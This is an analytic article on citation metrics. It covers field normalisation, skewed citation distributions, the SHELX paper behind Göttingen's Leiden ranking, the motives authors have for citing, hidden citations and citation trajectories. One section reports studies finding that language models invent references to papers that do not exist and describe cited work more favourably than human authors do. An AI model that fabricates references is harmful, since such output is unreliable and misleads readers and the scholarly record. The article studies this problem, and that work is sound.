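Field normalisation sets every field's average to 1, so analysts cannot use normalised citations per publication to rank fields. Without normalisation, the ranking partly reflects growth, coverage and referencing habits, and analysts cannot tell from the averages how much of it reflects anything else.

Bornmann and colleagues support normalisation because they think differences between fields come from citing behaviour, not quality. They contrast this with journals, some of which publish better papers than others, so comparing each paper only with others in its journal would hide real merit. But a similar problem could arise with fields if some are making more progress than others. Bornmann and colleagues do not test whether field averages reflect quality. Sjögårde and Didegah are more cautious and warn that very small categories may hide differences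 in "real" impact.

A field's normalized citation average can depend on how broadly the comparison category is defined. Lehmann and colleagues found that string theory papers averaged roughly twice as many citations as other papers in theoretical high-energy physics. String theory would therefore average well above 1 if compared with all papers in high-energy theory, but exactly 1 if treated as a separate field. The higher average might reflect string theorists' habit of giving more references, while an average of 1 would hide any real advantage they had.

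A partial solution is to weight each citation according to the paper it comes from. *Citation score normalized by cited references (CSNCR)* (Bornmann and Haunschild, 2016) describes one version, in which each citation counts as 1 divided by the number of linked references in the citing paper. A citation from a paper with 40 linked references is worth half as much as one from a paper with 20. This corrects for both long reference lists and good database coverage without forcing every field to the same average.

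In the earlier example, each citation would count as 1/20. The field of constant size would average 1, and the one that doubled every two years would average about 2.8. The remaining difference comes entirely from growth, though citations between fields would also contribute if the fields were not closed. Moed says that his own indicator, which divides a journal's citations per paper by its relative database citation potential, also does not account for the growth of a field's literature or for how often other fields cite it.

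Whether this remaining difference counts as impact depends partly on why fields grow. A discovery may open up a new topic and draw researchers into it. Sjögårde and Didegah accept that such a discovery may be highly cited because of its quality. In that case, correcting for growth would remove part of its influence from the measure. But they expect this to be true of only a few early papers in a growing topic. The others gain citations because they arrived early, even if they are mediocre. A fashion can also raise citations. In 2005, the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record. Papers about it multiplied and citations to the topic rose briefly, which one group of researchers called a "bubble".

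The average is also unnecessary as evidence of growth, because counting a field's papers shows how fast it is growing. If a high average comes only from growth, it adds no information to that count and makes the growth look like a property of each paper. Citations from other fields are more promising because they could provide information beyond the field's own size and citation habits.

### Citations from outside the field

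Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, used citations from other disciplines to study the influence of economics. They argue that researchers in those disciplines have less reason to follow economists' fashions or to please senior economists who might review their papers. Outside citations also depend less on what economists choose to publish. If economists write more papers on a subject, it will automatically receive more citations from within economics, but not necessarily from elsewhere.

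Angrist and colleagues examined citations between economics and 16 other disciplines, using Web of Science articles from 1970 to 2015. They defined each discipline as a set of journals, starting with one or two leading journals and adding others that those journals often cited. They calculated the share of each discipline's references that went to economics, sociology, psychology, political science and anthropology. They gave more weight to journals that mattered more to the citing discipline.

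This design avoids some of the problems with comparing averages. If computer scientists cite economics more than sociology, long reference lists in computer science cannot explain the difference, because the citations to both subjects come from the same lists.

Economics was the most cited social science in seven of the 16 disciplines and tied for first in two more. Near the end of the period it received just under 30 per cent of the references in finance journals, about 13 per cent in operations research (the mathematical study of planning and logistics) and 2 per cent in public health. In computer science its share rose from almost nothing before 1990 to about 1 per cent in the 2000s. Marketing and management cited psychology more than economics.

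Citations from other disciplines also helped Angrist and colleagues interpret a change within economics. Economists had increasingly cited empirical papers, but this was partly because they were writing more of them, and empirical papers tend to cite one another. Many other disciplines had also shifted towards citing empirical economics, which suggests that its rise was not only a fashion among economists. Computer science and operations research were exceptions and mostly cited economic theory.

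These results are good evidence that researchers in other disciplines read economics, but weaker evidence about the impact of an average economics paper, because Angrist and colleagues did not divide the citations by the number of papers each social science had published. A large discipline could rank first simply because it published more papers. The data also exclude books, which matter more in sociology and political science than in economics, and do not separate critical citations from others.

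Natural language processing (NLP), which develops software for working with human language, shows that a field can have many citations but a fairly narrow audience. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced about 1.8 million citations to about 77,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main collection of NLP research. It used the Semantic Scholar database, in which software assigns papers to 23 broad fields with 86 per cent accuracy.

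Computer science supplied 79.4 per cent of the citations to the NLP papers, and linguistics supplied almost half of the rest. Computer science's share rose from about 64 per cent in 1990 to about 81 per cent in 2020. The papers averaged about 24 citations each, but only roughly five came from outside computer science, so the total is a poor measure of NLP's influence on other subjects.

Wahle and colleagues also calculated a diversity index:

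diversity = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of citations that comes from each field. The index is 0 if they all come from one field, and it rises as they spread more evenly over many fields. A field that received 80 per cent of its citations from one source and 20 per cent from another would score 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. For citations to NLP, the index fell from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.42 in 2010, and then to 0.31 by the early 2020s. The average for all 23 fields stayed roughly level until 2010, and then fell less sharply than NLP's.

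The number of citations NLP receives from other fields can grow even as their share of its citations falls, so a falling share alone doesn't show that NLP has lost influence on those fields. Suppose a field receives 1,000 citations in one year, 360 of them from outside, and 100,000 in a later year, 19,000 of them from outside. The outside share has fallen from 36 to 19 per cent because citations from inside have grown faster, but the number of outside citations is more than 50 times as large.

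*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found this conflict between the share and number of outside citations among papers from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One group had very large citation totals, with only a small share from outside AI. Yet 52 per cent of its papers had at least one citation from health care, a higher percentage than in any other group. Papers that connected separate topics within AI had a larger share of citations from outside the field, but fewer outside citations overall.

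The results also depend on how a field's boundaries are drawn. Many of the outside citations to economics come from finance, which some people consider part of economics. Likewise, most of NLP's citations come from computer science, which usually includes NLP. Counting computer science as a separate field would make NLP look very influential, while excluding its citations leaves about a fifth of the total.

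Fields that produce tools may also receive more citations from other fields. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, across many disciplines, papers using AI methods were more likely to cite computer science than papers using other methods were. These citations are evidence that researchers in other fields are using work from computer science. But a biologist can use a new program to answer an old question faster, and cite the paper that introduced it, without changing what biologists study.

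## Can an average describe a field when a few papers receive most of the citations?

An average can also mislead because a few papers receive a large share of a field's citations. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) counted the citations to 1,046 papers from Brazil's main AI conference and found an average of 6.5 per paper. The median was only 2, meaning that at least half of the papers had two or fewer citations, and 26 per cent had none. One paper, which introduced the Portuguese language model BERTimbau, received 1,008 of the 6,765 citations.

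The 48 papers nominated for the conference's best-paper awards averaged 26.0 citations, against 5.1 for other papers, but the whole difference comes from one nominee, BERTimbau. The other 47 also averaged 5.1, so the nominees' higher average is weak evidence that the judges were good at spotting important work.

### How uneven are citations?

In *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates*, Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues (2010) counted the citations that 3.7 million articles from 1998 to 2002 each received over five years. In an average sub-field, about 69 per cent of articles had fewer citations than the mean, and together they received at most 21 per cent of the citations. The most cited 10 per cent received about 45 per cent.

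The lengths of reference lists are spread much more evenly than citations, since an author can list only so many works but any number of authors can cite the same one. About 57 per cent of articles had a shorter list than average, not far from the 50 per cent expected if the lengths were spread symmetrically.

The mean would still be a fair way to compare fields if citations were equally uneven in all of them, because a field with twice the mean would also have about twice the median. Albarrán and colleagues found some evidence that they are. Average citations differed greatly between the sub-fields they studied, but the most and least cited articles received nearly the same shares of citations in each sub-field.

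However, they left out the arts and humanities. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016) included them in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* and found that the top 10 per cent of papers from 2010 received 68.5 per cent of the citations in the humanities but only 40.6 per cent in the agricultural sciences. Citations can be even more uneven within narrow topics. The 692 papers on bias in AI examined in *Whose fairness?* (2026) have a mean of 93.5 citations and a median of 9, a ratio of about ten to one, compared with about three to one at the Brazilian conference. The assumption that citations are equally uneven is therefore reasonable for large scientific fields but poor for small topics.

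Bornmann and Leydesdorff also found that citations had become less concentrated. The top 10 per cent of social science papers received 66.4 per cent of the citations to papers from 1990, but 45.1 per cent of those to papers from 2010. This comparison is not quite fair, because the older papers had 25 calendar years to collect citations and the newer ones had five. Concentration remains high in the statistics journals covered by *StatCite* (2026), where about a fifth of the articles receive 80 per cent of the citations among those journals.

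### How one paper put Göttingen in second place

The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012 compared 500 universities by the citations their papers from 2005 to 2009 had received by the end of 2010. The University of Göttingen ranked second by MNCS, the average of its papers' normalised citation scores, scoring 2.04 behind the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 2.17. But it ranked 238th by top-10% share, the proportion of its papers among the 10 per cent most cited in their field and year.

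The two indicators were closely correlated (0.98) across the 500 universities. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) traced Göttingen's result to one article with more than 16,000 citations, which had also inflated the university's score in the earlier CWTS comparison of formulas. Without that article, Göttingen would have had an MNCS of 1.09 and ranked 219th.

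One paper among thousands can nearly double a university's mean normalized citation score (MNCS). Suppose a university has 5,000 papers, and all but one of them average 1.09. The remaining paper would need a score of about 4,750 to raise the MNCS to 2.04. A paper with 16,000 citations would have about that score if similar papers averaged 3.4 citations.

The article was Sheldrick's *A short history of SHELX* (2008), about a set of computer programs for crystallography. Crystallographers pass X-rays through a crystal, record how they scatter, and calculate from this where the atoms are. The chemist George Sheldrick wrote the first version of SHELX for these calculations at Cambridge around 1970, and kept developing it after moving to Göttingen. By 2008 it included the most widely used program for refining the structures of small molecules.

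Users had usually cited the unpublished programs themselves, because there was no general article to cite. Sheldrick wrote one, and suggested in the abstract that anyone who used the programs could cite it as a general reference. *SHELX makes an impact* (2010), an editorial in the journal that published the article, reports that it had received 6,653 citations by the end of June 2009. These citations raised the journal's impact factor to 49.9, from a normal level of about 2. More than 43,000 articles in the journals of the International Union of Crystallography alone had referred to the programs over the years, so users had needed something to cite long before 2008.

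SHELX did have a large influence. *George M. Sheldrick (1942–2025)* (2025), an obituary by former colleagues, credits it with transforming crystallography. Laboratories had previously used separate programs for separate steps, often written for one problem. SHELX combined the steps and worked for crystals of any symmetry. But most of this influence came from programs that were already decades old, some of them written at another university, and the article only described them. Habit may also explain some of the continued use, since Sheldrick wrote that people often chose two of the programs although "objectively superior" ones were available. Göttingen's MNCS therefore reflected how many people used one professor's software and was a very poor guide to the university's other research.

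### Four alternatives to the plain average

Suppose two fields have published ten papers each, with these citations:

Field A: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 180

Field B: 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17

Suppose also that a paper needs 16 citations to be in the top 10 per cent of the larger area that contains both fields.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 10 |
| Median | 2 | 10 |
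| Mean of logarithms, converted back to citations | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Top-10% share | 10% | 10% |
| 95% interval for the mean, from resampling | about 1 to 56 | about 7 to 13 |

Field A has twice the mean of field B, but a fifth of its median. The median describes an ordinary paper better, but A's median would be the same if its most cited paper had 8 citations instead of 180. The median is also too coarse for many real fields, because it is zero whenever more than half the papers are uncited. Albarrán and colleagues found zero medians so often that they had to give up a measure of spread that divides by the median.

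The mean of logarithms is a compromise. For papers with c₁ to cₙ citations, the calculation is

exp{[ln(1 + c₁) + … + ln(1 + cₙ)] / n} − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp reverses it. Adding 1 to each count is necessary because zero has no logarithm. The paper with 180 citations raises field A's ordinary mean from 2.2 to 20, but raises this version only from 1.6 to 3.0.

In *More Precise Methods for National Research Citation Impact Comparisons*, Fairclough and Thelwall (2015) tested the geometric mean on papers from nine countries in 26 fields. It was substantially more precise than the ordinary mean and, by their estimate, about twice as precise as the top-10% share. Most countries were still too close to tell apart within a single field, although a typical field had more than 5,000 papers a year. The geometric mean is more precise because it gives less weight to the most cited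 papers, but these may be the ones that matter most. It is also harder to interpret, because multiplying it by the number of papers does not give the field's total citations.

The top-10% share is the same for both fields, since each has one paper above the threshold. The paper with 180 citations counts for no more than the one with 17, and the paper with 15 counts for nothing. Scientific American's *The Leiden University Ranking* notes that SHELX likewise counted for no more than a paper that barely reached the top 10 per cent. Waltman and colleagues saw this insensitivity to very high citation counts as an advantage, and made the top-10% share the ranking's most important indicator of impact. The 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but using 5 or 20 per cent made little difference to universities' results, with correlations of 0.99.

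Tied citation counts can matter more in small sets of papers. Williams and Bornmann (2014), in *The substantive and practical significance of citation impact differences between institutions*, imagine 50 papers, of which three have 61 citations, seven have 58 and the rest have 1. The top 10 per cent should contain five papers, but including all or none of the seven tied at 58 gives ten or three. One solution is to count each of those seven as two-sevenths of a top paper, which brings the total to five.

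Top-10% shares, like normalised averages, cannot rank whole fields if each field has its own threshold, because every field's share is then 10 per cent. If the fields share a threshold, as in the example, differences in their reference lists and database coverage affect the shares again.

Resampling keeps the mean but shows how much it depends on particular papers. For the Leiden Ranking, Waltman and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from a university's papers, each with as many papers as the university had published. They put each paper back after drawing it, so a sample could include some papers several times and others not at all. They calculated the MNCS of each sample and reported the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the values.

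Field A's interval is so wide because about 35 per cent of samples leave out the paper with 180 citations and have a mean of around 2, while others include it two or three times. Göttingen's interval, from 1.06 to 3.95, was wide for the same reason. The SHELX article added 0.95 to the MNCS, so a sample that included it three times would score about 1.09 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.94, almost exactly the upper limit. Utrecht University, which ranked 35th, also had an unusually wide interval, from 1.24 to 1.86, again because of one paper.

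The meaning of such an interval is less clear when the analyst already has all the papers. Fairclough and Thelwall suggest treating them as a sample of the papers that could have appeared in similar circumstances. Waltman and colleagues prefer the term "stability interval", and claim only that it shows how sensitive the result is to changes in the set of papers. Under either interpretation, the interval does not account for errors that affect the whole set, such as poor database coverage, so a misleading average can still have a narrow interval.

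A comparison of fields would be more informative if it reported the mean, its interval and the median rather than any one of them alone. In the example, a reader would see that field A's lead depends on one paper, and would then need to find out what that paper did.

### When citations and impact come apart

The weight that the most cited papers deserve depends on how closely citations follow impact. Waltman, van Eck and Wouters (2013), in *Counting publications and citations*, built a simple model to explore what happens when chance weakens this connection. If an author wants to show that others have worked on a topic, and 20 papers would serve equally well, which one gets cited is largely luck. A paper's early lead from luck can then grow, because authors copy from one another's reference lists and search engines may rank well-cited papers higher.

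In the model, every paper has either high impact or negligible impact. Ten per cent of papers have high impact, and 10 per cent are highly cited, meaning in the top 10 per cent of their field, but they are not all the same papers. One scenario divides them as follows:

| | Highly cited | Not highly cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Low impact | 7% | 83% | 90% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

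Waltman and colleagues assumed these percentages for illustration, and they point out that nobody can observe a paper's impact directly. They also call the division into two kinds of paper highly unrealistic.

In this scenario, a high-impact paper has a 30 per cent chance of being highly cited (3/10), and a low-impact paper has a chance of about 8 per cent (7/90). High-impact papers are almost four times as likely to be highly cited, but 70 per cent of highly cited papers have low impact because there are nine times as many low-impact papers.

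Suppose one researcher publishes 100 papers, all with high impact, and another publishes 500, all with low impact. On average, the first will have 30 highly cited papers and the second 39. Counting highly cited papers therefore wrongly ranks the second researcher higher. The ranking would still be wrong if each published ten times as many papers, since they would have about 300 and 390 highly cited ones.

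Using the share of highly cited papers solves this case, since the first researcher has 30 per cent and the second 7.8 per cent. But it fails for a third researcher with 200 high-impact papers and 50 low-impact ones, who would have about 64 highly cited papers, or 25.6 per cent. This researcher would rank below the first despite having produced twice as many high-impact papers.

The same probabilities can be applied to two fields that share a citation threshold. If 20 per cent of one field's papers have high impact and 10 per cent of the other's do, their expected shares of highly cited papers are 12.2 and 10 per cent. The first field has twice the proportion of high-impact papers, but its expected share of highly cited papers is only about a fifth larger. If chance played a larger part in one field than in the other, the order could reverse.

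Waltman and colleagues show that different weights would correct the count if the role of chance were known. They use α for the proportion of all papers that have high impact but are not highly cited, which in the model equals the proportion that are highly cited but have low impact. It can range from 0, when citations identify impact perfectly, to 0.09, when they are unrelated to it. The weights are

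weight of a highly cited paper = (0.09 − 0.1α) / (0.09 − α)

weight of any other paper = −0.1α / (0.09 − α)

In the scenario above, α is 0.07, so the weights are 4.15 and −0.35. The first researcher then scores 30 × 4.15 − 70 × 0.35 = 100, the correct number of high-impact papers, and the second scores 39 × 4.15 − 461 × 0.35, which is close to zero. The negative weight offsets the low-impact papers that become highly cited by luck, and does not mean that a little-cited paper does harm.

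Waltman and colleagues regard this correction as mainly of theoretical interest because they see no obvious way to find α for a real field. Finding α would require evidence, independent of citation counts, of which papers influenced later research.

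## Does a citation show that the cited paper influenced the author?

Studying why authors cite other papers is one way to find out how closely citations reflect influence. Sociologists have offered two main accounts, which lead to different predictions about very highly cited papers.

### Repaying a debt or persuading a reader

The American sociologist Robert Merton regarded a citation as credit that scientists owe to those whose results they use. Scientists give their results away by publishing them, and they expect this credit in return. Supervisors teach this rule to students, and reviewers help to enforce it. If most authors follow it, a paper with 1,000 citations was useful for about 1,000 later papers.

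The sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that authors cite to persuade. In his view, they choose papers that their readers already consider important and correct, because citing such papers makes their own claims look sounder. Sometimes the cited papers have little connection to the argument. If he is right, a famous paper attracts citations from authors who took little from it, and its citation count overstates its influence.

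The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts held that persuasion is the main motive for citing. In 1986 they read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and judged that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover their influences. The papers contained 216, or 30 per cent of that number. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) again found that authors did not cite most of their influences, this time in biogeography.

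Garfield had by then dismissed this kind of finding as an "irrelevant truism" in *Validation of Citation Analysis* (1997). He objected that the MacRobertses relied on their own judgement of what was influential, and preferred studies that compare citation counts with experts' opinions. He was right that another reader might not arrive at 719. But omissions can distort comparisons even if nobody knows their exact number, because authors may leave out some kinds of work more than others, and the biogeography study found that they do.

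The persuasion account has difficulties too. Henk Moed and Garfield reasoned that authors with room for only a few references would keep the ones that mattered most to them. In four fields, much-cited, "authoritative" works made up a smaller share of the references in papers with shorter lists. This counts against name-dropping as the main motive, although papers with short lists may differ in other ways. Authors can also have several motives for citing the same work. When Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa about 900 of their references, they gave more than one reason for about 70 per cent of them.

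### Asking the authors

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked authors this question on a much larger scale. They chose papers from 2000, 2005 and 2010 in 15 fields, including biochemistry, economics and linguistics, and took equal numbers from every percentile of the citation ranking. They then found 2015 papers that cited them. In 2018 they emailed 63,049 of the citing authors and asked each about two references in one of their papers. About 15 per cent completed the survey, and the final data cover 17,154 references from 9,380 authors.

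The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Authors chose one of five answers.

| Rating | Influence | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very minor | The paper would have been very similar without it |
| 2 | Minor | It affected a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion |
| 3 | Moderate | It affected an important part, such as an additional analysis |
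| 4 | Major | It affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method |
| 5 | Very major | It motivated the entire project |

Excluding self-citations, 53.6 per cent of the references had at most minor influence, and 17.6 per cent had major or very major influence. "Minor" was the most common answer in 13 of the 15 fields.

The survey drew equally on every citation percentile, so it overrepresented papers with few citations compared with a typical reference list, where the most cited papers make up much of the list. Because influence varied with the number of citations, these shares do not describe a typical list.

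Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated how a reference's chance of having at least a major influence depended on how many citations it already had. They compared references given by the same author, so authors who call everything influential could not distort the result. In their model, the odds of major influence are multiplied by e^0.343, about 1.41, for each tenfold increase in citations. The table shows the chances they report for 1, 1,000 and 10,000 citations, with the values for 10 and 100 calculated from that factor.

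| Citations the reference already had | Chance of at least major influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 15.6% |
| 10,000 | 20.6% |

A citation to a paper with 10,000 citations was more than three times as likely to reflect major influence as a citation to a paper with one citation. This is good evidence against the idea that famous papers collect mostly empty citations while obscure ones collect sincere ones. Even so, about four in five citations to the most famous papers did not reflect major influence.

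Plain citation counts understate the lead of the most cited papers, though not by a large factor. If the chances in the table applied to every citation, one paper with 1,000 citations would have had a major influence on about 156 later papers, and a group of 100 papers with 10 citations each would have had a major influence on about 85. The ratio is less than two, although Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that the single paper is probably much more influential than the group. Duede (2022), in *Wha …?*, writes that the likelihood of significant influence "really spikes" only for papers with many hundreds or thousands of citations, but the model shows a steadier rise.

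### Can authors tell what influenced them?

The survey relies on authors' memories of choices they made about three years earlier. Some may have forgotten where an idea came from, and others may have wanted to appear well read. People are also not always good at explaining their own decisions.

The survey included an experiment to test whether respondents called papers influential because they looked impressive. About 15 per cent of respondents, chosen at random, saw each reference's citation count and rank before they answered. This information had no measurable effect on their answers about influence. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the respondents had already cited the papers and many probably knew which were famous. The experiment also could not detect honest mistakes of memory.

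Seeing a paper's citation count changed what authors thought of its quality. For papers cited less than the median for their field and year, it lowered the average rating of overall quality by 2.9 percentile points. Ratings of papers above the median hardly changed. A low citation count can therefore make a paper look worse.

Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that this affects influence as well, because researchers who expect little from a paper read it less carefully and so have less chance to learn from it. In the survey, authors knew the contents of little-cited papers less well and tended to have found them later, which fits this explanation. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) report in *Status drives how we cite*, an earlier version of the study, that authors found 58.2 per cent of their references before or early in the project, and that references they found later generally had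 less influence. But only the effect on perceived quality was tested by experiment. The evidence for the later steps is correlational, and the team suspects that real differences in quality matter more than citation counts.

Even if an author accurately reports that a paper greatly influenced their work, this does not show that the paper influenced the direction of the field, because the author might otherwise have found the same method or idea in another paper.

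Citations to papers that did not influence the author may make citation counts a better measure of quality. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, simulated researchers who read the papers they expected to be best, cited those that influenced them, and then filled the rest of their reference lists with papers that supported their argument. Citation counts followed quality more closely when the simulation allowed these supporting citations. Without them, a few excellent papers received nearly all the citations, and the counts could not separate good papers from poor ones. The result depends on the assumption that papers useful for persuasion tend to be fairly good, which may not hold in every field.

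### Judging a citation by its text

Surveys are too expensive to cover every citation in a field, so other researchers have tried to infer a citation's purpose from the words around it. In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged about 41 per cent to be perfunctory, meaning that the reference only acknowledged that someone else had worked on the subject and was not needed to understand the article. About 14 per cent disputed the cited work.

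In 2015, Marco Valenzuela and colleagues trained a program to recognise important citations, which they defined as those where the later paper used or extended the earlier work. They labelled about 450 citations between papers in computational linguistics and found that only 14.6 per cent were important. The program used clues such as how often the paper mentioned the cited work and in which sections. It could find 90 per cent of the important citations, but only 65 per cent of those it selected were important.

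The 14.6 per cent is close to the 17.6 per cent in the authors' survey, though the fields, samples and definitions differed. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that outside readers probably miss some influence, because a paper may strongly influence an author who mentions it only briefly.

Some evidence suggests that the textual clues are useful. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated the importance of every reference in one of their own papers. They rated references for concepts and methods higher than those for general background. The location, frequency and length of a citation also predicted its importance, though less well for self-citations.

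Language models can now write the passages that such programs classify. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) masked citations in more than 1,700 computational linguistics papers and compared the text six models generated with what the human authors had written, classing citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. The models favoured highly cited work most in supporting citations, and they described other research more positively than people did. If authors keep a model's wording, a classifier may attribute the model's positive tone to the author. An approving sentence would then be weaker evidence that the author had found the paper useful, or had read it.

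### Copied and coordinated references

Some authors cite papers they have hardly looked at. Bao and Teplitskiy mention a study of psychology articles in which 9.5 per cent of the sampled citations seriously misdescribed the cited paper.

Repeated misprints also show that authors copy references from one another. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined a famous physics paper from 1973 and found misprints in 196 of the references to it, but only 45 different misprints. One incorrect page number appeared 78 times, and dozens of authors are unlikely to have made the same error independently. This doesn't show that most citers had not read the original, as Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded, because an author can read a paper and still copy its details from another list. Software has made copying easier. The librarian Aaron Tay describes a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 per cent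 said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

Other citations come from pressure or from agreements between journals. Reviewers and editors sometimes ask for references that a paper does not need, and authors who want to be published have a reason to comply. Journals can also agree to cite each other. In 2013 the company that then ran Web of Science suspended the impact factors of several Brazilian medical journals whose articles had cited one another heavily. Such a scheme could noticeably raise the average for a journal or a small topic, but raising the average for a large field would take very many participants.

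### References to papers that do not exist

Language models have added a newer kind of error. When asked for references, they can produce a plausible title, authors and journal for a paper that nobody wrote. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in three preprint collections and a sample of biomedical journal articles. Some references had always failed to match any known title because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to fabrication. They estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

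By August 2025, fabricated references made up 0.39 per cent of references in preprints on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91 per cent on the social science server SSRN. They were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions.

Estimates of how many references are fabricated vary. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in a study published in *The Lancet* in 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. In total, they identified 4,406 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about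 0.005 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical articles in August 2025 was more than 50 times as high, at 0.27 per cent. Topaz and colleagues averaged over a longer period and identified individual fakes, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess. The level is uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise.

Fabricated references also appear in AI conference papers. Ansari (2026) studied 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted for 2025, and judged 66 of them to be entirely invented. In a wider search, *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two likely fabrications in about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers.

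Fabricated references have little direct effect on citations per publication, because a database normally has no record to link them to. They are more useful as a sign that an author let a model choose references and did not check them. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in papers that also contained fabricated ones went more often to productive and highly cited authors than the references in similar papers did.

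*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Algaba and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest about 274,000 references from memory. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the references existed, and about 90 per cent of those were among the 10 per cent most cited papers in their field. Newer models can search the web, so their choices may differ. But if many authors accept suggestions like these, the most cited papers will gain citations partly because they already have many. This would widen the citation gap between papers without necessarily raising a field's average citations per paper.

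### Ideas that authors use without a citation

Citation counts also miss influence. Physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper, because readers already know where the theory came from. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so well established that people stop citing its source.

In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured how often papers clearly mention a discovery without citing the work that introduced it. They call such a mention a hidden citation. They gathered the text around citations in about 700,000 physics papers and used a statistical model to group phrases and the papers cited alongside them into topics. They treated a phrase as a catchphrase for a topic if more than 95 per cent of its uses belonged to that topic, and a paper as foundational if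 it received more than 5 per cent of the topic's citations.

One of their examples is "quantum discord", a measure of how quantum systems are correlated. Of 1,919 uses of the phrase, 1,916 belonged to a single topic, and a 2001 paper received about 21 per cent of that topic's citations. When a paper mentions quantum discord but cites none of the topic's foundational papers, the mention counts as a hidden citation.

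Meng and colleagues found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. In four that they examined closely, hidden citations made up 34.6 to 65.8 per cent of all detectable credit. Authors were less likely to cite the foundational papers as time passed and when a topic was mentioned more often. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8. The researchers call these figures for single papers provisional because their method assigns mentions to topics and then divides them among papers.

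About 60 per cent of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work, often a review or textbook, which in turn cited a foundational paper. That work then gets the citation instead of the foundational paper, even if the original discovery had more influence.

A hidden citation does not prove influence either. An author can name a theory in an opening sentence without using it, just as an author can cite a paper for background. If the researchers surveyed by Teplitskiy and colleagues are typical, authors would also rate many of their hidden citations as minor. Counting hidden citations along with ordinary ones would measure attention more fully, but it would not separate the papers that changed someone's research from those that were only well known.

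Hidden citations could also affect comparisons between fields. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in computer science and biology, including for recent topics such as deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. They did not measure whether hidden citations are equally common in every field. If a field's discoveries quickly become common terms that researchers use without citing the original papers, its average would be lower than that of an equally influential field where researchers keep citing them.

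## How do citations to highly cited papers rise and fall over time?

Two papers with 200 citations each add the same amount to a field's citations per publication, even if one received nearly all of its citations within five years and the other received about eight a year for 25 years. Yet the two papers may have affected later research in different ways. A paper's citation history, the number of citations it receives in each year after publication, shows when those citations came.

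### Papers that fade and papers that last

Citations to a paper usually peak in the second, third or fourth year after publication, according to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Papers* page. Aksnes (2003) found in *Characteristics of highly cited papers* that highly cited papers also tend to rise and decline this way. The study examined the most cited of more than 45,000 papers by Norwegian researchers between 1981 and 1996. Citations generally fell steeply five years after publication, though individual papers varied a lot. But Aksnes selected the papers by their citations in the first five years, which favours early peaks, and acknowledged that this could miss papers whose citations grew slowly.

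Baumgartner and Leydesdorff (2013), in *Group-Based Trajectory Modeling of Citations in Scholarly Literature*, used a statistical method from criminology to group 2,139 articles from the 1996 volume of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* by how their citations changed over time. Citations to two groups of highly cited articles rose steeply at first. In one group, with 4.1 per cent of the articles, citations peaked after a few years and then declined. In the other, with 1.3 per cent, they stayed high until the data ended in 2011. Baumgartner and Leydesdorff call the first kind "transient knowledge claims" and the second "sticky knowledge claims". They found the same split among moderately cited articles.

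In virology, citations to the transient groups peaked after about two years and citations to the sticky groups after about four, so a two-year citation window cannot tell them apart. Early citations were a poor guide to lasting attention. Another team had named a 1996 article in *Nature* as "fast-breaking" because it was cited so quickly, but it peaked at 52 citations in 1999 and ended up 174th among the journal's 873 articles from 1996.

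The boundaries between such groups depend partly on judgement. For the chemistry articles, the statistical test kept favouring more groups, so Baumgartner and Leydesdorff chose the number themselves. Among 79 articles in information science, a group with late-rising citations appeared when they divided the articles into five groups, but not into three or four.

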